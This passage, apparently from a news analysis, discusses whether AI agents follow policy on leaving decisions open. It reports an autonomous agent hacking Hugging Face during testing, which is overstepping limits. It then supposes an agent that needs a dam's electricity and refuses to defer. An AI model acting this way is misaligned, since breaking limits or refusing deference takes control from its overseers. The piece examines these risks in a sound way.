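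Better rules would not help with an agent that ignores them. CNA notes that the October revision followed OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The agent broke a limit, and a clearer policy on undecided choices would not necessarily have stopped it.

The near-perfect results of the reasoning models are still encouraging, because they suggest that more capable systems can follow an instruction to leave a gap open. But those models were acting as graders and had no apparent stake in which answer won. An agent that needed the dam's electricity to complete its task would lose something by deferring, and the grading tests did not measure whether a model would defer in that situation.
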